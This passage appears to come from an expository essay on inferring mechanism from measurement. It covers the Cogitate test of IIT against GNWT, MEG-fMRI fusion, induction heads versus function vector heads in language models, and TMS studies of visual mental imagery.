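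MEG did detect orientation information in the prefrontal cortex, but only just above chance. Because of the inverse problem, part of a strong posterior signal can seem to come from the prefrontal cortex, and Ferrante and colleagues say that such leakage is possible here. Leakage seems more likely than a real signal, which both of the other methods would have had to miss despite their different weaknesses. If MEG picked up leakage, GNWT met the content criterion for category but not for orientation.

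The researchers also added prefrontal activity to a classifier that already used posterior activity. As IIT's proponents had predicted, this did not improve its accuracy with intracranial EEG or MEG. But the result fits GNWT too, because a broadcast can repeat information without adding any, so this comparison could have contradicted only IIT.

### How long the activity lasted

Of the 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex, 25 recorded activity that tracked how long a picture stayed on the screen. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every category of picture, and 13 did so only for particular categories, mostly faces. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 showed sustained activity, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared. IIT therefore passed by the criteria set in advance, but on less than 4% of the posterior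 electrodes. IIT's proponents argue that the small number is not a problem, because local changes in activity may be enough to change what a person experiences.

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts that GNWT's proponents had predicted, one after a picture appeared and one after it disappeared. This negative result is fairly strong, because 123 of those electrodes did respond when a picture appeared, and the analysis found both bursts at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but after only about 0.15 seconds, earlier than predicted.

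Ignition may still have happened where there was no electrode. MEG covers the whole cortex and might have settled this, but neither theory's model fitted the MEG data in the gamma band (fast rhythms, here 60 to 90 cycles per second), even in posterior areas with strong signals. In a slower band, MEG did show the double burst in some places, including the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, but that result depended on the analysis settings and might again have come from leakage. MEG therefore neither confirmed nor seriously contradicted the intracranial result.

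Ferrante and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which measures how alike the brain's activity patterns are for different pictures. In the intracranial recordings, posterior patterns distinguished faces from objects for the full 1.5 seconds that a picture was shown. Prefrontal patterns distinguished them after the picture appeared but not after it disappeared, even when the picture was relevant to the task. The results for face orientation fit IIT poorly, because posterior patterns distinguished orientations at first but stopped after half a second, although the face was still in view. The MEG data supported neither theory on category, identity or orientation.

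### Which areas acted together

The connectivity prediction concerned areas that respond selectively to faces or objects. Under IIT, these areas should synchronise with V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex, for as long as a picture is in view. Under GNWT, they should synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex. The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. Brain signals rise and fall rhythmically, and on trial $j$ one area's rhythm runs ahead of the other's by some angle $\theta_j$. Over $N$ trials, the measure is

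$$\text{PPC} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(\theta_j - \theta_k).$$

It equals 1 if the angle is the same on every trial and is close to 0 if the angle varies at random.

Neither theory did well on this measure. Intracranial EEG found brief, low-frequency synchrony with V1 and V2, whereas IIT's proponents had predicted sustained synchrony in the gamma band. It found no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex at the time GNWT's proponents had predicted. MEG found early, low-frequency synchrony with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex. Most of the synchrony came from the areas' direct responses to the picture. Two areas that each respond to a picture after a fixed delay will look synchronised even if they do not communicate.

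Phase is hard to measure in signals from large populations of neurons, so the researchers then tried dynamic functional connectivity, which measures whether the strength of the signals in two areas rises and falls together. They first removed the direct response to the picture. Intracranial EEG now showed gamma-band connections between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas, at the time GNWT predicted. Connections with V1 and V2 were brief for objects and scarce for faces, which still went against IIT. MEG found brief connections between face areas and both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, at slower frequencies. fMRI, using its own connectivity measure, also linked the face area to V1/V2 and part of the prefrontal cortex, but it could not show when the areas interacted and found nothing similar for objects.

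GNWT's prediction failed on the measure chosen in advance but held on an exploratory one. These results don't contradict each other, because signals can vary together in strength without keeping a steady phase difference. The exploratory result deserves less weight because a second measure gives the theory another chance to succeed. It would deserve more if a new study preregistered that measure and replicated the result.

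The test of IIT had a different weakness. It required a precise recording of fast rhythms in V1 and V2 for as long as a picture was in view, but only 12 electrodes were in those areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG covers V1 and V2, and its data favoured the absence of gamma synchrony, but it can mix signals from nearby areas. fMRI can't follow such fast rhythms. The methods made up for many of one another's weaknesses, but none was well suited to recording fast rhythms in V1 and V2.

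### How the two camps replied

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023, and Quanta Magazine reported in *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) that neither theory had won outright. In the published paper, the consortium calls the lack of sustained posterior synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of ignition when a picture disappears the most substantial challenge to GNWT.

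*‘Adversarial’ search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (Bownds, 2023), a blog post about a news report, quotes IIT's proponents as concluding that the results support their claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor a global broadcast is necessary. The recordings can't establish this, because nobody switched off a participant's prefrontal cortex to find out what people would experience without it. GNWT's proponents, like IIT's, also expect information about content in higher sensory areas.

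IIT's proponents blamed the missing synchrony partly on the 12 electrodes. They also suggested that the synchrony may occur at slower frequencies, and that small eye movements may have shifted the picture onto different neurons in V1 and V2 after the first half-second. Researchers could test these suggestions, but the one about frequency changes the prediction after the result was known. Another complaint was that the analysis included electrodes that were not active throughout, contrary to the preregistered rule. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed the rule because coverage was sparse, and report that they found similar results when they analyzed only the active electrodes.

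According to Bownds, supporters of the prefrontal view responded that the first round had limitations and that further experiments would support their view. No burst appeared at the end of a picture, but their best specific defence is that Melloni and colleagues had predicted one only if the person consciously detects the picture's disappearance, which participants had no need to notice. Ferrante and colleagues argue that the change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered. To settle this, an experiment would have to check separately whether people noticed the disappearance. Otherwise, supporters could explain away any missing burst by assuming that people hadn't noticed.

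GNWT's account of the time between the bursts has also changed. In the 2023 plan, activity could fall back to baseline while the person still saw the picture. Gibbons and colleagues, whose predictions also come from proponents of the theories, now describe the workspace as actively maintaining the information for as long as the person is conscious of it. The consortium's prefrontal recordings seem to fit this version worse than the older one, because category information faded there within a few tenths of a second. The new version might still hold if the parietal part of the workspace maintains the information.

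Theorists could also save either theory by keeping its mathematical or computational core and changing where in the brain they place it, as Ferrante and colleagues point out. IIT's proponents already say that a prefrontal region with suitable connections could belong to the conscious network. Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that GNWT's proponents could limit the prefrontal cortex's role to abstract content such as categories. Such changes may be legitimate, since the core never specified a location. But the experiment then counts only against particular proposals about anatomy and timing, not against either theory's core.

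Successful predictions would not have singled out one theory either, because recurrent processing theory, which explains consciousness by feedback within sensory areas, shares IIT's prediction about posterior content. The missing prefrontal content also counts against some higher-order theories, in which the prefrontal cortex supplies what a person sees.

### Adding single neurons and interventions

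Melloni and colleagues also planned a second human experiment, in which a distracting task makes people miss some pictures that are physically as strong as the ones they see. This would allow the comparison between seeing and not seeing that the first experiment lacks. But it would still only record brain activity, so it could not show whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary.

Gibbons and colleagues plan to test this more directly in macaques and mice. While the animals respond to some pictures or sounds and ignore others, Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that pick up individual neurons, will record from prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas. On some trials, the experimenters will disturb the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and optogenetics, which silences neurons with light, in mice. This should change what a classifier can read from the parietal cortex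 if GNWT is right, whereas the information should survive in parietal or sensory areas if IIT is right. The researchers will count a Bayes factor as strong evidence only above 10 or below 1/10, a stricter standard than the factor of 3 that Ferrante and colleagues often used.

The criteria again allow both theories to pass. GNWT passes if the disturbance changes parietal decoding in macaques and lowers it in mice, while IIT passes if decoding from parietal or sensory areas stays above chance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in both species, where chance is 50%, both theories would pass. A fall to chance, or no change, would distinguish between them much better.

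Even then, the result would be about information rather than experience. The protocol assumes that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli because these are strong and last a long time. A classifier can also read information that the brain does not use. If a classifier could still decode the stimuli from posterior cortex while the prefrontal cortex was silent, IIT's proponents would still have to argue that the animal went on seeing. The protocol appeared in February 2026 and reports no results.

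## Combining evidence about where with evidence about when

The Cogitate researchers analysed their fMRI, MEG and intracranial recordings separately and then argued about whether the results agreed. Researchers can also merge a slow measurement that locates activity well with a fast one that locates it poorly, to estimate when each brain region represents something. This is difficult because the two measurements have no common unit. fMRI gives a value for each voxel and MEG gives one for each sensor, and because of the inverse problem, researchers can't simply assign a sensor's signal to a voxel.

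In *Resolving human object recognition in space and time*, Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva (2014) got round this with representational similarity analysis, which the Cogitate researchers also used. The method works with either instrument. It describes a region, or a moment, by how much the activity differs between each pair of stimuli, so researchers can compare these differences instead of the signals themselves. The set of differences is often called the geometry of the region or moment.

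### How fMRI-MEG fusion works

Sixteen people looked at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects under MEG and again in an fMRI scanner. Each picture stayed on the screen for half a second.

For each millisecond of the MEG recording, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of pictures, using all 306 sensors. They used its accuracy as a measure of dissimilarity. Chance accuracy means the two patterns are alike, and near-perfect accuracy means they are very different. Ninety-two pictures form 4,186 pairs, so each millisecond has 4,186 dissimilarities.

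For fMRI, they took the pattern of voxel activity that each picture produced in a region, and calculated 1 minus the correlation between the patterns for each pair. This gave every region a list of the same 4,186 pairs. The last step, called fusion, is to correlate the list for a region with the list for a moment:

$$F(\text{region}, \text{time}) = \rho\left(d_{\text{region}}^{\,\text{fMRI}},\ d_{\text{time}}^{\,\text{MEG}}\right)$$

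Here $d$ is a list of dissimilarities and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. A high value means that pairs with more dissimilar responses in the region also tend to have more dissimilar MEG signals at that moment.

A made-up example with four stimuli, and so six pairs, shows the calculation. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | Region A | Region B | MEG at 100 ms |
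|---|---|---|---|
| Face, hand | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Face, apple | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hand, apple | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Face, hammer | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hand, hammer | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Apple, hammer | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Without ties, Spearman's correlation for $n$ pairs is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The MEG ranks differ from region A's by 1 in two rows, so $\sum D^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. For region B, $\sum D^2 = 68$ and $\rho = 1 - 408/210 = -0.94$. At 100 milliseconds the MEG signal therefore has region A's geometry.

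In the real data, the match with V1 peaked 101 milliseconds after the picture appeared (95% confidence interval 84 to 109). The match with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area further along the visual pathway that helps people recognise objects, peaked at 132 milliseconds (129 to 290). The wide interval makes the timing of the IT peak rather uncertain, but the order of the two areas is better supported. When Cichy and colleagues compared the curves directly, the MEG signal resembled V1 more early on and IT more later. They also checked a neighbouring part of V1 that responds to a part of the visual field where no picture had appeared, and it matched the MEG signal significantly less well.

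Fusion also helped the researchers investigate whether visual areas keep information or lose it after passing it forward. They trained a classifier on the MEG signal at one moment and tested it at another, which works only if the brain's activity distinguishes the pictures in a similar way at both. A classifier trained at about 100 milliseconds still worked between about 200 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the geometry it picked up matched V1. Activity also stayed similar between about 250 and 500 milliseconds, and this matched IT. The picture was gone by 500 milliseconds, so input from the screen can't explain all of the V1 result. The researchers think the brain was actively maintaining the information.

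A second paper by Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva, *Similarity-Based Fusion of MEG and fMRI Reveals Spatio-Temporal Dynamics in Human Cortex* (2016), compared MEG with fMRI at every voxel instead of in chosen regions. They centred a small sphere on each voxel in turn, computed a list of dissimilarities from the voxels inside it, and correlated that list with the MEG list for every millisecond. This produced a map of correlations across the brain for each millisecond. The correlation appeared first at the back of the brain, then spread forwards along the underside of the temporal lobe (the ventral stream) and up into the parietal cortex (the dorsal stream), reaching the parietal cortex at about 140 milliseconds.

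The paper reports two experiments, but the first reused the 2014 data, so only the second is an independent replication. The second had 15 participants and 118 pictures of objects against natural backgrounds. The match began at about 70 to 80 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 60 in the first experiment. Most areas in both streams peaked significantly later than early visual cortex, but only one comparison between a dorsal and a ventral area was significant. The results therefore support a spread from early to later areas but don't establish which stream is ahead.

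### Regions with the same geometry

Suppose a third region in the example, C, ranks the six pairs exactly as A does. The formula uses nothing about a region except its list, so $F(C, t)$ equals $F(A, t)$ at every moment. If A responds at 100 milliseconds and C at 300, the curves for both regions will have both peaks, and nobody can tell from the curves which region produced which peak. More participants would not help; the researcher needs other stimuli, chosen so that A and C rank the pairs differently, or another method, such as electrodes in one of the regions.

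A match between MEG and a human brain region shows that they share a geometry, but concluding that the region was the source of the signal takes a further argument. A 2014 result from Cichy and colleagues illustrates this. They compared the human MEG signal with earlier recordings from single neurons in the IT of macaques that had seen the same 92 pictures. The correlation peaked at 141 milliseconds, close to the result for human IT. This is good evidence that the two species represent objects similarly, but the monkeys' neurons did not produce the human signal.

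Fusion also can't recover timing that the scanner has blurred. Each region has one fMRI list, which sums up several seconds of activity. If V1 distinguished pictures by their edges at first and by their categories later, after feedback from other areas, its list would mix the two. Cichy and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell which region dominates the MEG signal at a given time but can't separate the early and late phases of one region's response. The search with small spheres also relies on local groups of neurons carrying the information, so it could miss a representation that is spread thinly over the cortex.

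Later researchers have tried to relax some of the assumptions. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* points out that the usual analysis gives every voxel and sensor equal weight and depends on the chosen measure of similarity. Its much larger set of recordings made it possible to predict a region's fMRI response directly from MEG patterns by regression, without lists of dissimilarities. The regression would still not separate two regions whose responses rise and fall together across the pictures.

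A high correlation also does not show what the shared geometry represents. When participants see several objects while doing several tasks, activity in a region may match activity at a moment because both distinguish the objects, or because both distinguish the tasks. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* addresses this problem with model-based fusion, which adds lists of what each explanation predicts and estimates how much of the match each one accounts for.

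This makes it possible to include rival explanations in the analysis. *Spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object recognition under uncertainty in humans* describes two accounts of what happens when people recognise a picture that is hard to see. In the first, recognition makes brain activity less variable, so recognised pictures produce similar patterns. In the second, the brain enters one of two states, so unrecognised pictures should also produce similar patterns. The accounts make the same predictions for pairs of recognised pictures and for mixed pairs, so only pairs in which the person recognised neither picture can distinguish them.

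### Word meanings and the slow scanner

Olaf Hauk's review *Only time will tell* describes several disputes that fMRI alone can't settle about how the brain handles meaning. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand the word "hammer" partly by reactivating the systems they use to see and handle hammers. A critic can reply that people first understand the word without those systems and then picture a hammer. In both cases, a scan would show activity in sensory and motor areas.

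People can read a word, decide something about its meaning and press a button within about half a second, but the fMRI signal sums activity over several seconds. The signal therefore also includes activity from whatever the reader thinks about next, such as a personal memory that the word brings to mind. This also affects the common comparison between real and invented words. Invented words may not bring any memories to mind, so an area that responds more to real words may be involved in recalling past events rather than storing meanings.

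EEG and MEG can rule out some of these explanations. If motor activity appears only when the person presses the button, it came too late to contribute to the decision. If it appears very early, deliberate imagery is an unlikely explanation. But Hauk mentions a proposal that timing does not count against, in which the motor areas become active in parallel and only add a "coloring" to a concept that other areas supply.

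Settling other disputes requires evidence about both location and timing. Some researchers think a single hub binds the different aspects of a word's meaning, but they disagree about whether it lies in the anterior temporal lobes or the angular gyrus. Others think there are several hubs. Hauk argues that a hub should become active before the sensory and motor areas it connects, or at least at the same time. Different hubs may also be active at different times, for example one for quick access to a word's meaning and another for fitting the word into its context.

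Slow measurement matters more because later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones, so an early visual area can contribute at two stages. Hauk cites a study in which the reader's task changed the brain's response to certain properties of words before 250 milliseconds, while later effects did not depend on the task. An average over the whole period would have mixed the two stages and might have missed a brief early effect.

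Fusion may not settle the hammer case, though it seems a natural way to approach these questions. If people keep imagining a hammer for a second or two, the imagery may dominate the fMRI list for the motor cortex. Fusion would then show when the geometry of the imagery appears, and might not reveal an earlier, briefer contribution to meaning.

### What averaging over trials hides

Averaging a fast instrument's recordings across trials can also mislead researchers. The average firing rate of some neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex keeps rising while the monkey makes a decision, but neuroscientists have disputed what happens on a single trial. The rate may ramp up gradually as evidence accumulates, or it may step up suddenly at a time that varies between trials.

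Suppose the rate starts at 10 spikes per second and ends at 50 after 400 milliseconds. On the ramping account it rises steadily on every trial. On the stepping account it jumps from 10 to 50, and the jump is equally likely at any moment in the 400 milliseconds. After $t$ milliseconds a fraction $t/400$ of the trials have jumped, so the average rate is

$$10 + 40 \times \frac{t}{400},$$

which is also the ramp. The averages are identical however many trials the experimenter records.

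The accounts do differ about single trials. Halfway through, the rate should be near 30 spikes per second on every trial if it ramps, but either 10 or 50 on nearly every trial if it steps. However, one neuron produces too few spikes on a single trial to show the difference. In a window of 50 milliseconds, a rate of 30 gives 1.5 spikes on average, and rates of 10 and 50 give 0.5 and 2.5. If the spikes come at random, a count of one or two occurs on about 60% of ramping trials and a little over 40% of stepping trials. Researchers therefore have to fit a model of each kind to many noisy trials, and the result can depend on which versions of ramping and stepping they fit.

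Recording many neurons at once makes single trials much more informative. Twenty such neurons would together produce about 30 spikes in the window if they ramp, and about 10 or about 50 if they all step at the same moment, which is an easy difference to detect. However, if each neuron steps at its own time, their total ramps even on one trial, because the experimenter has averaged over neurons instead of trials. The population record can then rule out a shared step, but ruling out separate steps still requires looking at the individual cells.

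The lists used in fusion also come from repeated presentations, so a match that peaks at 132 milliseconds doesn't show whether the response came at about that time each time someone saw the picture or varied considerably from one viewing to the next.

### Training checkpoints as a time axis

Researchers can observe a network's whole development, but only part of a brain's. They can save a checkpoint of the network at any step of training, run the same tests on each one, and find out which parts formed before an ability appeared. This approach became prominent through research on in-context learning, a language model's capacity to use earlier text in its prompt to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights.

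Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from attention heads called induction heads, which continue earlier patterns. For example, a text might contain "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the key computed from that information, so the head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it.

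Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the model's loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A difference of 0.4 nats, the unit of loss here, means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, in a geometric average.

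"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines 34 transformers over the course of training and gives six arguments that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The first is that the two appeared together. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window. After the change, one model also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, which is consistent with induction heads repeating "Dursley", the name that had followed "Mrs" until then.

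Two events can coincide because a third causes both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned at that point to combine the work of several layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Their second argument partly addresses this. They altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

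$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. An induction head then no longer needs a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. One-layer models have no second attention layer to combine with the first, so the rival explanation can't account for their improvement. It could still account for part of the improvement in large models.

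The third argument is that removing induction heads from small attention-only models (ablation) eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The fourth consists of examples from a 13-billion-parameter model, in which heads that copy random sequences also did more abstract things. One attended to the matching word in another language. Another matched lines such as "April fish" to earlier lines of the same type (a month and an animal), with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. The fifth is that the weights of a small model show how an induction head works, and the sixth is that small and large models look alike on all the measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same.

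The researchers rated how strongly each argument supports the claim that induction heads do *most* of the in-context learning:

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Shift together when the architecture changes | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | None |
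| Abstract behaviour of particular heads | None | Plausibility |
| Mechanism read from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | None | Analogy |

The six arguments are much weaker for large models than for small ones. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the full-scale models, and they analyzed only about 15 points in their training, so it was less surprising that changes appeared to coincide. They also caution that the mechanism could change after the early window while the score stays level. They consider the claim better supported at the sudden change than at the end of training.

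Researchers can intervene on checkpoints as well as observe them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ablated heads separately at each checkpoint of a small transformer. Before the sudden change, heads in the first layer contributed directly to the output. By the end they no longer did, and the second layer, where the induction heads had formed, mattered more. The researchers also fixed the attention pattern of one second-layer head throughout training, so that it behaved like an induction head from the start. When the imposed pattern was strong, the model learned along an exponential curve instead of improving suddenly. As they weakened it, learning slowed, and at zero strength the sudden change returned. In this model, at least, the suddenness seems to depend on a part that the network otherwise has to learn.

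### Induction heads and function vector heads

Other researchers had meanwhile proposed a second mechanism for how a model learns from examples. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by "big:". Some heads produce a function vector, which represents the task of giving the opposite. If a researcher adds this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often does the task anyway. An induction head, by contrast, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, and "big" has not occurred earlier in this prompt. The two mechanisms therefore seem to be rival explanations.

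Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They gave each head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention the head paid, at each repeated token, to the token that had followed it the first time. For the function vector (FV) score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's activation with its average $\bar{a}$ from intact prompts for that task:

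$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$, so the score measures how much one head's activation restores the correct answer.

The top 2% of heads by induction score counted as induction heads, and the top 2% by FV score counted as FV heads. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. FV heads were usually in slightly later layers than induction heads. But in most models a typical FV head scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads similarly had high FV scores.

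Because of this correlation, ablating one type of head can also remove heads of the other type. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, so removing the top 10% by induction score removes about 100, which probably include many of the 20 or so FV heads. The first ablations were consistent with this overlap. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads, and the effects of removing FV and induction heads converged as the researchers removed more heads. They then repeated the ablations of each type while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now had about as little effect as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two types mattered about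 equally.

These tests measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in bigger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore came from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the most important reason for the disagreement, ahead of the earlier focus on small models and the failure to control for the correlation between the scores.

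The comparison may still favour FV heads somewhat. The FV score selects heads already shown to raise the probability of the correct answer on similar tasks, whereas the induction score selects heads by where they attend on random text. Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested heads on separate tasks, which prevents direct leakage, but a head chosen for its effect on some tasks is more likely to affect similar ones. Protecting only the top 2% also leaves some FV heads with fairly high induction scores in the ablated group, and these heads may do some induction too.

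The ablations were done on fully trained models, so they don't show what those models relied on earlier in training. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so strong FV heads can't explain the first improvement. Induction heads may well have contributed at first and become less important later, which would fit Olsson and colleagues' greater confidence about the early window. The step numbers are approximate because the researchers examined only eight checkpoints.

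Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads and found that many of the eventual FV heads had first scored high on induction, then lost that score as their FV score rose. None of the heads that ended as induction heads had made the reverse change. These changes aren't visible in the average scores, which show one group of heads rising early and another rising late, as if the two developed separately.

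They offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which some heads give up once they have learned the more effective mechanism. The second is that an FV head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention now serves several purposes. They prefer the first because removing FV heads that lack high induction scores still does a lot of harm, which is hard to explain if induction is an essential ingredient. But some FV heads didn't have a high induction score at any checkpoint, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every head.

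The order of events doesn't establish that induction helps FV heads to form, since induction may just be easier to learn. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the FV heads. If FV heads still formed at the usual time, that would be strong evidence against the stepping-stone explanation. If they formed late or not at all, that would support the explanation, although the experimenters would have to check that the intervention hadn't just slowed the model's learning overall.

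## Testing whether observed activity is used

A classifier can read information from activity that plays no part in what a person or a model does. Suppose one brain area distinguishes faces from houses and sends the result both to the areas that control speech and to another area that does nothing with it. A classifier trained on that other area might identify the picture perfectly, but the person would answer just as well without the area. Experimenters also give the classifier the right answers during training, which the brain doesn't have, so the classifier can learn a pattern that no downstream neurons can read. To test whether activity is used, researchers therefore have to change it as well as read it, as the Braille experimenters did with magnetic pulses.

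### Picturing stripes with the eyes closed

*Mental Images and the Brain* (Kosslyn, 2005) describes a 1970s dispute about what happens when people picture something. Zenon Pylyshyn and others held that people represent an imagined object in the same form as they represent language. Kosslyn and his colleagues held that the representation depicts the object, meaning that each part of the representation corresponds to a part of the object, and the distances between its parts roughly match those in the object.

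Early visual cortex seemed to offer a way to decide, because neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring groups of neurons there. Kosslyn argued that if mental images depend on activity in this area, they can't consist only of language-like descriptions.

*The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery* (Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1999) used two methods on one task. Volunteers closed their eyes, pictured sets of stripes and compared them, for example by length. Positron emission tomography (PET), which maps blood flow with a radioactive tracer, showed activity in area 17 (also called V1). In the other half of the study, the researchers applied repeated magnetic pulses to the middle of the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, before volunteers did the task. The volunteers did worse than after a sham treatment, and by a similar amount whether they pictured the stripes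 or could see them.

| Explanation | PET during imagery | After TMS |
|---|---|---|
| V1 takes no part in imagery | No extra activity | No impairment |
| V1 becomes active only as a by-product | Activity | No impairment |
| V1 contributes to imagery | Activity | Impairment |

The PET result counts against the first explanation but fits the other two, since higher visual areas could perform the task without V1 and activate it only as a by-product, through their connections back to it. The TMS result counts against this by-product explanation. The PET result also makes the TMS result easier to interpret. A magnetic pulse triggers activity of its own, which might disrupt a task by adding noise to an area that the task does not normally activate. This is less likely here because the scans showed that V1 was active even without a pulse.

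### The critics' replies

Some laboratories could not find the activity in V1. Kosslyn suspected that their baseline was the reason, because they had subtracted blood flow at rest, when participants lay in the dark and pictured blackness. His group repeated an imagery task with two baselines. V1 was more active during imagery than while participants listened to words, but no more active than at rest, because rest activated V1 more than listening did. This explained only some of the failures, since another group used a listening baseline and still found no V1 activity when participants imagined blocks pointing in various directions. Kosslyn concluded that V1 takes part mainly when the task requires fine detail of shape.

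Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, made the more fundamental objection that finding out whether imagery involves the visual system doesn't settle whether images are picture-like. A computer can store a photograph in a file whose physical layout looks nothing like the photograph. Similarly, V1 could contribute to imagery without displaying a picture.

Kosslyn's side did have evidence about layout. Imagining small objects activated a part of V1 further back in the head than imagining large ones did, and the same difference appears when people see small and large objects. Pylyshyn replied that this shows only that the activity moved. The picture theory was supposed to explain why people take longer to scan across a large imagined object, which would require the active region to get bigger. His distinction seems right, and it limits what the TMS result can show. The pulses established that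 the occipital cortex contributes to comparing imagined stripes, but they can't reveal the form in which it represents them.

The two sides also disagreed about a patient who had one occipital lobe surgically removed. After the operation, her mental images were about half as wide but just as tall, as expected if imagery uses the map in V1. Pylyshyn suggested that she had spent nearly a year learning how the world now looked to her, and reproduced that when asked to imagine something. This reply works less well against the TMS experiment, because the volunteers did the task immediately after stimulation, with no time to learn.

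### Images without V1, and V1 without images

*Modelling perception as a hierarchical competition differentiates imagined, veridical, and hallucinated percepts* cites cases of people who report mental images despite near-complete damage to V1 on both sides, which is evidence against V1's role in mental imagery. *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus* (Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues, 2021) combined many brain-imaging experiments and found that imagery engaged the fusiform gyrus, a higher visual area, but not early visual cortex.

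Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, thinks that both results are compatible with a role for early visual cortex in fine detail. People often leave details out of what they imagine. In one experiment, participants pictured someone knocking a ball off a table, and most hadn't imagined basic details such as the person's clothes. Patients without V1 may therefore have only coarse images, though nobody has yet tested this carefully. The combined scans may miss activity in early visual cortex because its response changes with an object's position and size. If participants each imagine a tree differently in these respects, averaging their scans can remove the signal.

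Dijkstra also explains why overall activity may be the wrong measure. Imagery may work by suppressing neurons that don't fit the image, in which case total activity could stay level or fall while the pattern still carried information about the image. *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* reports a result that fits this idea, in which a weak electrical current that made visual cortex less excitable strengthened people's imagery. This is causal evidence that visual cortex plays a role in imagery, although the effect is the opposite of what we would expect if more activity meant more imagery.

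A classifier can detect such patterns, but they don't guarantee that the person has an image. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, studied people with aphantasia, who cannot form visual images. When these people tried to imagine something, a classifier could identify it from V1 activity as accurately as it could for people with ordinary imagery. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object to calling this unconscious imagery, because imagery usually produces patterns that resemble those of perception, and these don't. Under either interpretation, V1 contains the information without the person experiencing an image. Dijkstra's proposal could still be right if detail in early visual cortex is necessary but not sufficient for a detailed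 image, for example because other areas also have to receive it.

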